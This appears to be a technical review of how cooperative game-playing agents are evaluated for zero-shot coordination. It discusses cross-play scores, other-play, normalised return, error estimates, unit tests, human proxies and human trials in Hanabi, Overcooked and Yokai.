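The self-play scores are nearly identical, but the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. Other-play accounts for only part of the rise. The extra task alone raised the cross-play score more than other-play alone did, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. Adding other-play to the extra task raised the score by a further 4.4 points.

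One bad agent can also greatly lower a method's average, because each of the 12 agents takes part in 22 of the 132 cross-play pairings. Given the two cross-play columns, the worst agent trained with other-play alone must have averaged only about half a point with the other eleven, which lowered the whole group's average by three points.

Other-play has done less well in newer games. Chirra and colleagues list its scores in Yokai, a cooperative game in which players look at face-down cards and try to group them by colour. With nine cards and perfect memory, it scored 6.6 in self-play and 4.8 in cross-play. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, it scored 122 in self-play and 4 in cross-play. Language-model coding agents now do much better in both games.

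### When the best method is itself arbitrary

Treutlein and colleagues showed that other-play can fail even when every training run succeeds. Their example is a two-round game with two identical levers. In each round the players gain a point if they pull the same lever and lose a point otherwise. Before the second round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

In the first round the players can only guess, so their expected score is zero. If their guesses match, they can win the second-round point by both repeating the same lever or both switching to the other one. If the guesses differ, they guess again. The guesses match half the time, so each plan earns 0.5 points on average. Neither plan depends on how the levers are labelled, and both score the same under other-play. In the researchers' experiments, some training runs produced agents that repeated and others produced agents that switched.

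An agent that repeats and an agent that switches lose the second round whenever they match in the first, so they average −0.5. If half the runs learn each plan, cross-play pairs average zero, the same as they would get by guessing in both rounds.

Treutlein and colleagues then define the problem more exactly, as the label-free coordination problem. Each party receives the same game with its labels shuffled, trains a team using the agreed algorithm, and sends one member of that team to play with the other parties' agents. The best algorithm gives these mixed teams the highest average score. In the two-lever game the maximum score is 0.5, and an algorithm reaches it only if all its runs choose compatible plans. Other-play doesn't guarantee this, so it is not optimal.

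A tie-breaking rule solves the problem. In the experiments, each party trained up to 32 policies with other-play and kept the one that scored highest on a fixed function, a neural network with random weights that assigned an arbitrary number to each possible course of play. Every party used the same network, so they tended to pick the same plan. Cross-play scores came close to the theoretical maximum, and the paper proves that other-play with a suitable tie-breaking rule is optimal.

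But parties that all adopt the same random network have made an arbitrary agreement, as drivers do when they all keep left. Zero-shot coordination was meant to rule out such agreements, but the best solution here depends on one. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the definition of the problem needs to change.

Some ties have a more natural solution, such as a shared preference for simple plans, which might lead everyone to repeat the lever that worked. In other games no tie-breaking rule helps. The researchers describe a variant in which the two players have different roles, and other-play always assigns one of them to change levers after a failed first round. The choice of player is arbitrary, and the researchers would prefer an agent that randomises, but other-play never produces one in that game.

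In Treutlein and colleagues' revised problem, the parties share only high-level ideas, not code or random seeds, so each writes its own program. Treutlein and colleagues admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague, and they offer no formal version of the problem. This makes it hard to prove that any method is optimal, but the revised problem is closer to what separate firms face when they have read the same paper.

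### From seeds to implementations

Ordinary cross-play is much easier than the revised problem, because the agents come from one program and differ only in their seeds. Hu and colleagues also varied the network design, which seems to have affected coordination. Among the agents trained with other-play alone, those with the simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, while more complex networks led to different strategies. The researchers also mention a published self-play agent that averaged 20.99 with partners differing from it only in seed. They chose that agent for its high cross-play score, so the figure isn't typical, but it shows how well a self-play agent can do with partners this similar.

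In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the implementation matters. They made 22 versions of other-play for Yokai by changing details that independent programmers might well choose differently, such as the type of network, its initial weights and how the learning rate changes during training. They ran each version with eight seeds, giving 176 policies, some of which took nine hours to train on a graphics processor.

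The researchers discarded the eleven versions that averaged less than 5 points in self-play. Among the remaining eleven, cross-play scores averaged 4.89 for agents from the same version and 4.85 for agents from different versions. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

This is good evidence that, for other-play in Yokai, testing with different seeds gives about the same answer as testing with different competent versions, so a tester can use seeds alone and need much less computing. The agents may still coordinate poorly, but changing these details doesn't reduce their performance beyond what they already lose with other seeds.

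Discarding half the versions narrows the result. The filter is reasonable if every firm checks its agent in self-play and repairs a weak one before release. If some firms don't, their agents' partners will encounter the kind of agent that Wolski and colleagues left out, and the study doesn't estimate how much this would hurt performance.

One team also made all the surviving versions by altering a single base algorithm, so they shared that team's interpretation of other-play. Independent programmers might disagree about more basic matters, such as which symmetries a game has, and other-play depends on those symmetries. Wolski and colleagues say that their findings may not extend to other games, base algorithms or coordination methods. There is some reason to doubt that they extend to Hanabi, where Chirra and colleagues report that a standard reinforcement learning algorithm scored 15.63 across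 seeds, and 24.43 in a version with a stronger bonus for varied actions during training.

### Partners from other algorithms

A harder test pairs agents from different training methods. Lucas and Allen call this inter-algorithm cross-play and the ordinary kind intra-algorithm cross-play. A method's inter-algorithm score is the average return its agents get when paired with agents from all the other methods in the experiment.

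If most of the other methods were designed for zero-shot coordination, they may share ideas that make their agents compatible with one another. Lucas and Allen therefore add a one-sided score, which uses only partners from methods that were not designed for zero-shot coordination. In their experiment, these methods were SAD and two older self-play methods.

One study collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods and had every pairing play 2,500 games, almost 41 million in all. The results for four of the methods show the main pattern.

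| Method | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | One-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | Not scored |
| SAD with the extra task and other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with the extra task and Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-belief learning ranks first when its agents are paired with others trained by the same method, and last when they are paired with agents trained by other methods. It trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed player had made them, starting with a player that moves at random. In theory, this leads every training run to the same policy, which explains the perfect agreement between runs. Agents trained in other ways would not be expected to arrive at that policy.

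Any-Play, the researchers' own method, trains an agent with a partner that switches between styles of play, and rewards the pair when the agent can tell which style the partner is using. It did best with partners trained by unfamiliar methods, but scored a point or two lower in self-play.

Across the nine methods, the correlation between same-method and other-method scores was only 0.24. Nine methods are too few to measure a correlation well, and most of the agents came from closely related methods. Lucas and Allen note that 74 of the 104 agents they borrowed from earlier work used SAD. Even so, the result for off-belief learning is too large to attribute to noise.

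Later researchers use these measures under various names. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) defines both ordinary and inter-algorithm cross-play as measures of zero-shot coordination. Kang and colleagues use "held-out XP" for tests with partners from other zero-shot methods. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) report the one-sided score alongside the ordinary one because they consider neither adequate alone. Partners from the same method may be too familiar, and a few self-play methods cannot represent every unfamiliar partner.

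Hui and colleagues tested agents with 40 self-play partners in Hanabi. Off-belief learning scored 23.80 with agents trained by the same method and 3.80 with the self-play partners, while other-play scored 14.94 and 13.48. The two methods rank in the same order as in Lucas and Allen's study, but the one-sided scores are much higher than in that study, where other-play scored less than 6. The studies used different partners, so their one-sided scores can't be compared. Hui and colleagues also found that nearly every agent worked well with some of the 40 partners, while others were hard to work with.

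The order reverses with a different partner, so these results don't show that off-belief learning is unable to coordinate with strangers. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained a bot that prefers to hint by colour. Off-belief learning scored 21.78 with this bot. Other-play, whose agents mostly hint by rank, scored 4.05, despite averaging 21.77 in ordinary cross-play.

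### Who can rely on a cross-play score

Hu and colleagues proposed cross-play as an easy first test. They argued that if agents trained with the same method can't work together, they are unlikely to work with anyone else. Chirra and colleagues likewise call a high score across seeds necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination.

A high cross-play score is not sufficient to show that an agent will work well with unfamiliar partners. The Hanabi method that scored 24.43 across seeds scored only 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions human players use. Whether a high score is necessary depends on the partners. If every party uses the same method, a low cross-play score means that their agents will fail together. But a firm that builds one agent to work with other people's systems may not care how it does with another agent like itself. In Lucas and Allen's experiment, SAD agents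 scored higher with other methods' agents than with other SAD agents.

A high cross-play score is evidence that agents trained separately by different parties using the same method will probably work well together. This is useful to an industry body that wants to recommend a training method to all its members, but less useful to a single firm that can't tell which methods its competitors are using.

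Lucas and Allen's figures allow a rough estimate of how widely a method would have to be adopted for it to be the better recommendation. Suppose a fraction f of an agent's partners use the recommended method, and the rest resemble the self-play agents in the one-sided test. Off-belief learning would then average 24.2f + 1.0(1 − f), and Any-Play with the extra task would average 20.4f + 7.4(1 − f). These averages are equal when f is about 0.63, so off-belief learning, despite its higher cross-play score, is the better recommendation only if more than about 63 per cent of the partners use it too.

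## Turning the results into a score

Testers usually report the plain average over partners as the score, which can hide a near-total failure with a weak partner. Suppose a pool has three partners, with whom an agent could earn at most 100, 100 and 20 points respectively.

| | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 100 | 100 | 20 | 73.3 |
| Agent A | 90 | 80 | 2 | 57.3 |
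| Agent B | 75 | 70 | 18 | 54.3 |

Agent A has the higher mean, although it earns only a tenth of the possible points with partner 3. The maximum score with that partner is so low that even scoring zero would lower an agent's mean by less than 7 points.

### Normalised return

Normalised return corrects for this by dividing the agent's return with each partner by the return of that partner's best response:

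J(π, k) / J(BR(k), k)

where BR(k) is the best response to partner k. Agent A's normalised returns are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10, with a mean of 0.60. Agent B's are 0.75, 0.70 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.78. B now leads, and its worst result is 0.70 against A's 0.10.

Wang and colleagues introduced this measure in ZSC-Eval under the name best-response proximity:

BR-Prox(π) = Aggr over k of [ J(π, k) / J(BR(k), k) ]

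"Aggr" is the method the tester uses to combine the ratios, such as the mean or the median. In a game with more than two players, k is a group of partners.

Dividing by the best response's score changes how much each partner counts. In the example, a point earned with partner 3 counts five times as much as a point earned with either of the others. That makes sense for measuring how well an agent coordinates with each kind of partner. But if the agent will work with all three equally often and the only goal is to serve as much soup as possible, the raw mean is the right score and A is the better choice.

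The ratio can also give an agent a high score for teamwork when its partner needs no help. For example, even a player choosing random actions would have a normalised return close to 1 in most kitchens if paired with the ICRL4AHT partners that do the whole job alone. A tester can correct for this by subtracting the random player's return from both the numerator and the denominator. If the denominator is then close to zero, the partner gives no information about teamwork, and the tester can leave that partner out.

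### Mean, interquartile mean and minimum

Wang and colleagues combine the ratios using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. Outliers have little effect on it, so it is more stable than the mean when there are few training runs. However, it discards results from the partners with which the agent fails worst.

Suppose agent C has a normalised return of 0.80 with each of eight partners. Agent D has 0.85 with six of them and 0 with the other two.

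| | Mean | Interquartile mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent D | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0 |

The interquartile mean ranks D first, even though D is useless to a quarter of its partners. Wang and colleagues recommend also reporting the range of the middle half of the results, but that range also excludes D's two failures.

The minimum exposes these failures but depends on a single partner. It can only stay the same or fall as the tester adds partners, so minimums from pools of different sizes aren't comparable. Bad luck in a few games can also lower it. The average over the worst quarter of partners is steadier, and here it would be 0.80 for C and 0 for D. No single number replaces a list of every partner's results, which is short for a pool of 20 or 30.

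### When the best response is not the best

Normalised return requires the best response's return, which testers can rarely calculate exactly. For each test partner, *JaxAHT* trains an agent with that partner alone. It then pairs every test partner with every one of these agents and uses each partner's highest return as the estimate.

Even so, some agents in the *JaxAHT* benchmark scored higher with a partner than the agent trained to be that partner's best response. The researchers think this is because the benchmark agents had practised with varied partners and could transfer what they learned, while the best-response agent had to learn everything from one partner that may have been hard to learn with. The best-response agents also trained for only 10 million time steps, compared with at least 30 million for the agents in the benchmark.

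An estimate that is too low inflates every agent's score and can change the ranking. If the true best response to partner 3 earns 40 points instead of 20, B's normalised return with that partner falls from 0.90 to 0.45, and A's falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

| Best-response return with partner 3 | Agent A, normalised mean | Agent B, normalised mean |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 40 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
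| 64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

B's lead shrinks from 0.18 to 0.05. If the true figure were above 64, A would lead, although neither agent had played any differently.

For its final results, *JaxAHT* raised each partner's best-response estimate to the highest return that any agent had achieved with that partner. This is sensible, but an agent's score then depends on which others are in the study, and adding a stronger agent later may lower the existing scores. Publishing the raw returns and the best-response estimates alongside the ratios lets others recalculate the scores.

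### How certain the score is

A cross-play average combines many scores from fewer independent training runs. Twelve runs, for example, give 132 cross-play scores, and one bad agent lowers 22 of them. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual average is unbiased but the usual estimate of its error is not, because that estimate treats the scores as independent.

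Their alternative uses each run only once. In a two-player game, the tester sorts the twelve runs into six pairs, averages the two seatings within each pair, and calculates the standard error from the six results. If σ is the standard deviation of the results, the usual formula applied to all 132 pairings gives a standard error of σ/√132, or 0.09σ. With six independent results it is σ/√6, or 0.41σ, nearly five times as large. The tester can still report the average over all the pairings with this larger error, which is cautious because that average is at least as precise as the average over six pairs.

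The drawback is that each independent result takes two runs in a two-player game and five in a five-player game. A single run of five-player Hanabi took Forkel and colleagues more than 100 hours on one graphics processor. They kept the usual formula for their main Hanabi results, partly to save computing time and partly to match earlier papers.

Those results suggest how misleading the usual formula can be. Four runs of a standard learning algorithm in two-player Hanabi averaged 15.45 in cross-play, with a reported standard error of 1.89. Elsewhere in the paper, four runs with apparently the same settings averaged 22.78, almost four standard errors higher. The self-play scores also differ slightly (24.51 and 24.18), so the researchers may have changed some other setting.

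Small samples are especially risky because cross-play scores tend to fall into separate clusters, as Wolski and colleagues observed in Yokai. Suppose each training run settles at random on one of two conventions, and a pair scores 24 if its conventions match and 0 if they don't. The true cross-play average is 12. With four runs, there is a one in eight chance that all settle on the same convention. The tester would then see 24 in every cell and conclude that the method was perfect. With twelve runs, the chance is about one in 2,000.

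In one version of other-play that Wolski and colleagues tested, three of eight runs produced noticeably weak agents, and at least one of those agents appears in 18 of the 28 possible pairings. The researchers present this as a reason to use each run in only one pair, but on average weak agents appear in the same share of pairs either way. Using each run once improves the error estimate, but only more runs can show whether three weak agents in eight is typical.

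Confidence intervals for tests with a fixed partner pool don't measure how much the score depends on the choice of partners. *JaxAHT* calculates its intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the existing results and checking how much the average varies between them. It draws separately for each partner, so every sample contains the same partners. The interval therefore covers chance differences between training runs, but even a narrow interval doesn't mean that the score would be similar with a different pool.

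### Comparing methods with equal effort

Tuning can change a score by much more than any of these errors. Forkel and colleagues changed only one setting in four-player Hanabi, raising the training bonus for varied actions from 0.01 to 0.05. The cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10, while the self-play score fell only from 24.59 to 24.34. A researcher who compared a new method with the 0.01 version could report a large improvement that tuning alone would have produced.

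The *JaxAHT* benchmark is meant to prevent this by giving competing methods equal resources. The researchers tried up to 140 combinations of settings for each method on each task, then trained the method five times with the best combination. Each method that generates its own practice partners had a total of 195 million time steps, or 390 million in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen, where learning is slower. The five tasks were two sizes of Level-Based Foraging, two Overcooked kitchens and a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three ranks.

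ROTATE, Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi were the strongest methods overall, and each was best on at least one task. Fictitious Co-Play's strong result is surprising, since its weaknesses helped motivate the later methods. The researchers suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for computing power.

They also compared a plain learning agent with two agents that build an internal description of their partner during play. One of these, MeLIBA, did substantially better than the plain agent in Overcooked, where partners take different roles and the right response varies a lot. In Level-Based Foraging the three agents did about equally well, and in small Hanabi both partner-modelling agents did much worse than the plain one. Averaging the results across games would hide this pattern, so a designer should look at the results for the game most like the intended use.

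### Whether the game tests coordination

An accurate score can still be a poor measure of coordination if the game barely requires any. In Gessler and colleagues' experiments, plain self-play agents scored 259 with themselves and 257 with strangers in Cramped Room, the simplest Overcooked kitchen. In Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone, they scored 278 with either kind of partner. A high normalised return in either kitchen is therefore almost no evidence that an agent can work with strangers.

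Researchers disagree about how well self-play agents work with unfamiliar partners in Forced Coordination, where neither cook can finish a dish alone. Wang and colleagues found that they do well, but the agents Gessler and colleagues tested scored 199 with themselves and 138 with strangers, and some pairs failed completely. The two studies used different partners. The choice of average may also matter, because an interquartile mean discards many of the complete failures.

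Wang and colleagues found that a kitchen showed the differences between the methods more clearly when the cooks had to interact more often, for example by passing ingredients in both directions or sharing a narrow corridor. Adding more recipes also helped. A larger population of practice partners clearly improved the results only when there were several recipes.

Low scores with strangers can be misleading too. Gessler and colleagues built a game that requires no convention between players. One player sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button it presses, an odd-numbered bulb lights up for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so the second player can always identify the animal. Self-play agents still failed with strangers because each had learned only about the bulbs its own partner used. A second player trained with a partner that pressed buttons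 at random got every answer right.

Their Overcooked experiment, in which some agents practised from situations collected in mixed pairings, indicates how much of the failure in each kitchen has this cause. The same experiment in OvercookedV2 gave different results. In the three new kitchens below, only one cook can see which recipe to make. In Grounded Coordination, that cook can give up a few points to press a button that shows the other cook the recipe. In Test-Time Protocol Formation, the only reliable clue is a signal after a correct delivery. In Demo Cook, the other cook has to work out the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

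| Kitchen | Self-play | With strangers, ordinary practice | With strangers, practice from mixed situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination (original game) | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit (original game) | 163 | 59 | 140 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | −17 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation, simple | 145 | −81 | −55 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 112 |

Broader practice brings scores in the original kitchens close to the self-play level, but leaves scores below zero in two of the new ones. Those two are therefore better tests of whether strangers can interpret each other. Demo Cook is a less clear test, because broader practice more than tripled the score there. These 2025 results are for agents trained by reinforcement learning, and language-model coding agents have since done much better in OvercookedV2.

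Somebody who only wants to know whether an agent will cope may not care why it fails, because an agent that freezes in an unfamiliar situation is as unhelpful as one that misreads a signal. The cause matters a lot when trying to fix the agent, because practice in more varied situations may stop it from freezing but won't teach two agents to interpret signals the same way.

### Measuring how much teammates rely on each other

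Another way to check whether a score reflects teamwork is to count how often one player uses what the other has done. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) calls this interdependence. One player's action makes the other's possible, as when one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. The paper counts the exchange as constructive if the onion ends up in a finished soup and the cooks have not simply passed it back and forth.

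The researchers recruited 36 students and paired them with agents trained by four methods. In Forced Coordination, where the cooks must cooperate, the correlation between the team's reward and its constructive exchanges was 0.81. It was 0.19 in Counter Circuit, where one cook can do everything, because teams there can earn the same reward with very different numbers of exchanges. When agents played Counter Circuit with their own copies, COLE and HSP both earned 120 points, but COLE's team averaged 10.2 constructive exchanges and HSP's averaged 1.8.

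The students often put something down that the agent could have used. The agents failed to take up between 70 per cent (COLE) and 98 per cent (Fictitious Co-Play) of these offers in Counter Circuit, and between 37 and 41 per cent in Forced Coordination. These figures probably overstate how often the agents ignored an attempt to cooperate, because putting an onion on a counter counts as an offer even if the person only wanted free hands.

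A low count is not always a fault either, because two people who work separately may get more done than two who keep handing things over. In Counter Circuit, though, passing onions across the middle is faster than carrying them round, so the agents were missing an opportunity. The count is most useful alongside the reward. A high reward with few exchanges suggests that the partner may be doing most of the work, and the tester should check how the agent does with a partner that needs help.

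### Tests for particular failures

Averages also hide failures that are rare in the test but may matter in use. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, borrowed a solution from software engineering, where programmers write unit tests that each check one specific case. They placed Overcooked agents in situations where the right action was obvious and recorded how often the agents took it. For example:

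- A finished soup is sitting on a counter, and the agent should deliver it.
- The partner is blocking the onion supply, and the agent should use an onion from the counter.
- The partner has stopped moving, and the agent should take over its work.

The researchers made several versions of each situation with small changes in position, because a trained agent may pass one and fail the next. They ran every test 50 times. None of the trained agents scored above 65 per cent. A hand-built planning agent scored 86 per cent on tests of unusual situations and 95 per cent on tests of unusual partners, so the tasks were not unreasonably hard.

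Agents that scored higher on the unit tests did not always earn a higher average reward. When Knott and colleagues started practice games from situations in recorded human play, the unit test scores rose, but the average reward with 20 held-out partners stayed the same or fell, depending on which partners the agent had practised with. A designer who looked only at the average would have rejected a change that made the agent more reliable in unusual situations.

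The opposite happened when they mixed two kinds of practice partner, models that imitated people and models that planned ahead. Average reward rose significantly compared with using imitation models alone, but the unit test scores stayed about the same. The researchers think reward rose because the held-out partners were an equal mixture of the same two kinds.

Knott and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust, because the tests cover only the failures somebody has thought of. The tests also don't measure how often each situation will come up in use. The researchers left out situations where the right action was ambiguous. If the partner is empty-handed, for instance, fetching either a plate or an onion may be reasonable, depending on how the partner likes to play. Conventions matter most in those situations, so a tester still needs games with unfamiliar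 partners to find out whether an agent can handle them.

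## Whether the scores predict results with people

When researchers check these scores with partners from outside the laboratory, they most often use people. The trials are small because people play slowly and have to be paid. Some trials compare the points that teams earn, while others ask people which agent they liked, and the two measures can give conflicting results.

### Two Hanabi bots and twenty people

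Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with a self-play bot and one with an other-play bot, in random order, knowing nothing about either. Some Hanabi decks are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each bot.

| Bot | Cross-play score | Score with people | Games ended by three wrong plays |
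|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 20.99 | 9.15 | 85% |
| Other-play | 22.07 | 15.75 | 45% |

The self-play bot's cross-play partners differed from it only in their random seed. The other-play figure is an average across agents that also varied in network design, and the bot tested with people was the one with the best cross-play score. With people, the other-play bot did better than the self-play bot on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three. If the bots were equally good, a result this lopsided in its favor would occur about four times in a thousand.

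The self-play bot lost more than half its score when its partners were people. Agents from the same program can share habits that no person would guess. The score of 20.99 therefore showed that the bot's way of playing still worked with a different seed, but it showed very little about whether a stranger could follow it. The cross-play scores ranked the two bots correctly, but the gap between them was about one point in cross-play and 6.6 points with people.

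Hu and colleagues let a team keep its points after a third wrong play, which raised both bots' average scores. If those games had counted as zero, the self-play bot could have averaged at most 3.75 points (0.15 × 25), because only 15% of its games avoided a third wrong play and the maximum score is 25. The other-play bot could have averaged at most 13.75.

Twenty games per bot are enough to detect a difference of 6.6 points, but not a small one. Each average had a standard error of about 1.2, so the difference between them had a standard error of roughly 1.7, if we ignore the matched decks. Reducing that 1.7 to 0.5 would take about 230 people.

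The result also depends on which people take part. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, a 2022 study of the card game Hanabi, paired two agents trained with the help of human game records with a range of strangers. The researchers gave everyone random usernames and made the agents pause before moving, so that people could not easily tell which players were programs. Both agents outscored human experts who had more than 500 hours of practice each and were given the same task. The agents tended to do better than the experts with non-expert partners, but the experts had a clear lead with expert partners. The groups were small and the statistical errors large, but a trial that recruited only beginners would probably have made the agents look better than one that recruited only experts.

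### Ranking five methods in Overcooked

Wang and colleagues tested whether training methods rank in the same order with their generated test partners as with people. They recruited 152 people through a university and kept valid data from 145, aged 18 to 35. Each person played about a minute with each of seven agents in two kitchens, in random order, and could tell the agents apart only by colour.

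The published comparison covers five of the seven methods. MEP, which is new here, gives its practice partners a bonus for varied behaviour. The table ranks the methods, with 1 as the best.

| Kitchen and partners | MEP | FCP | HSP | COLE | Self-play | Correlation with human ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring, people | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
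| Human proxy | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.90 |
| Self-play partners | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 0.70 |
| Counter Circuit, people | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | |
| ZSC-Eval partners | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Self-play partners | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 |

The human proxy is a model trained on records of human play. The correlation is Spearman's, which for five ranks without ties is

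1 − (sum of squared rank differences) / 20

In Coordination Ring, the ZSC-Eval ranking and the human ranking differ only in the order of HSP and FCP. Each is one place off, so the squared rank differences sum to 2 and the rank correlation is 0.90.

A rank correlation across five methods can establish very little. Five of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of 0.90 or more, so a random order would do that well about 4 per cent of the time. It would reach 0.60 or more 17.5 per cent of the time (21 of the 120 orders). In Counter Circuit, the correlation is 0.60 instead of 1.00 only because the proxy swaps HSP and MEP.

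Self-play also finishes last in every row, which makes all the partners look more accurate than they are. Leaving it out gives these correlations for the other four methods:

| Partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Human proxy | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 0.40 | −0.80 |

A random ordering of the four methods would score at least 0.80 one time in six. ZSC-Eval still does best, and self-play partners look like a poor guide to results with people in Counter Circuit. But two kitchens and four methods are too few to show that ZSC-Eval's partners would rank a new method correctly. Ranks also leave out the size of the gaps between methods, so the check doesn't show how many points an agent would earn with a person.

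### Two trials from 2026

Kang and colleagues tested seven methods in five Overcooked kitchens, with a human proxy and with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one for every combination of method and kitchen, without knowing which method had produced the agent. The agents came from five training seeds per method, so the result doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

The researchers' own method, which trains an agent with partners that avoid certain situations, came first in all five kitchens, both with the proxy and with people. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, and participants gave it the highest ratings for coordination. This was an easy test of the proxy, though, because the method also had the highest cross-play scores. A harder test would be whether the proxy can correctly rank methods that perform similarly.

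*Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise tested its method first with a proxy and then with people. With people, its agents scored 22 to 47 per cent higher than those of HiPT, an earlier method, depending on the kitchen. That supports the method, but a comparison with one rival is weak evidence about whether the proxy predicts results with people.

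### How researchers build a human proxy

The simplest proxy comes from behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took in each recorded situation. Most Overcooked proxies use the small set of recorded trials that Carroll and colleagues released in 2019. For each kitchen, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) trains one proxy for practice on 9 to 14 of these trials and another for the final test on 3 to 5 separate ones. The test proxy for the Forced Coordination kitchen is trained on three trials, each about 1,200 time steps long.

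Newer datasets are larger. *JaxAHT* includes 1,299 games of Level-Based Foraging from 180 people. For Hanabi, it refers researchers to the proxies that Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built for the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, using 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live.

Even with that much data, models trained only by cloning were fragile. They copy people well in familiar situations, but an unusual move may lead to a position that no recording covers. When they played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11 to 18 per cent of two-player games and 66 to 76 per cent of three-player games.

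Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training the models by self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The training minimizes

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(clone, proxy)

where L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, D measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the cloned model's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and λ sets the balance. The four final proxies, two for each number of players, used values of λ from 0.1 to 0.3. They scored zero in fewer than 1 per cent of games. When the researchers set λ to zero, the models quickly lost their human-like play and coordinated badly with the proxies.

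The researchers then checked whether the proxies still resembled people:

- **Playing with the clones.** The proxies usually coordinated well with the original cloned models, though some games failed completely.
- **Predicting moves.** In two-player games the proxies' likeliest action matched the person's 63 per cent of the time, 3 to 8 percentage points less often than the clones' did. In three-player games the figure was about 44 per cent.
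- **Style of play.** When a hint was available, people in two-player games gave one on 47 per cent of turns, and the proxies on 45 and 48 per cent.

These checks validate the proxies as models of the recordings. None involved a live player, and Dizdarević and colleagues say that direct play with people would be the ultimate validation.

Researchers can test agents against the proxies only through an online interface. They must register an experiment in advance, and then receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games. With free access, somebody could train or tune an agent until it played well with those few proxies but not with other partners. The organisers released only 3,079 human games for training, partly to encourage methods that need little human data.

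| Agent, two-player game | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to a clone trained on the released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 14 |
| Clone trained on the released games | 2.12 | 0 |

An agent trained as a best response to clones of the full dataset scored 22.59. Off-belief learning reached about 93 per cent of that score without any human data. Its near-perfect cross-play score with other off-belief learning agents predicted this result better than its very low scores with self-play agents. Other-play's median is five points above its mean because many of its games went well but others were lost, and this challenge scores a lost game as zero.

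### Points and preferences

A person may dislike an agent that scores well. Ho Chit Siu and colleagues reported in 2021 that a Hanabi team's score was only weakly related to how much people liked the agent, and that people rated other-play poorly despite its high scores with other programs. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that learned agents had begun to score slightly higher than agents with hand-written rules, but people still regarded the rule-based agents as better teammates.

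*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with a trial of 241 people. Each person played four games, the first for practice, with each of two agents drawn from a set of eight that included a bot making random moves. People rated each agent they played with on teamwork, trust, predictability and similar points, and the researchers combined these answers into a single teamwork rating.

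| Score | Correlation with rating, all agents | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play, same method | not calculated | 0.23 |
| Cross-play with other kinds of agent | 0.37 | 0.05 |

Including the random bot makes most of these scores appear to predict people's ratings, because it plays badly with everyone and nobody likes it. Without it, even the score a person has just earned with an agent accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.20, squared). The correlation between ratings and cross-play with other kinds of agent is indistinguishable from zero. Other-play and Any-Play scored highest on that measure but received low ratings, while the off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings.

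Obvious mistakes may explain part of this. Participants could press a button when a partner's move seemed questionable. Of the presses after an agent played a card, 43 per cent concerned a card already known to be unplayable. Other-play and Any-Play, when paired with programs, made this mistake more often than most other agents.

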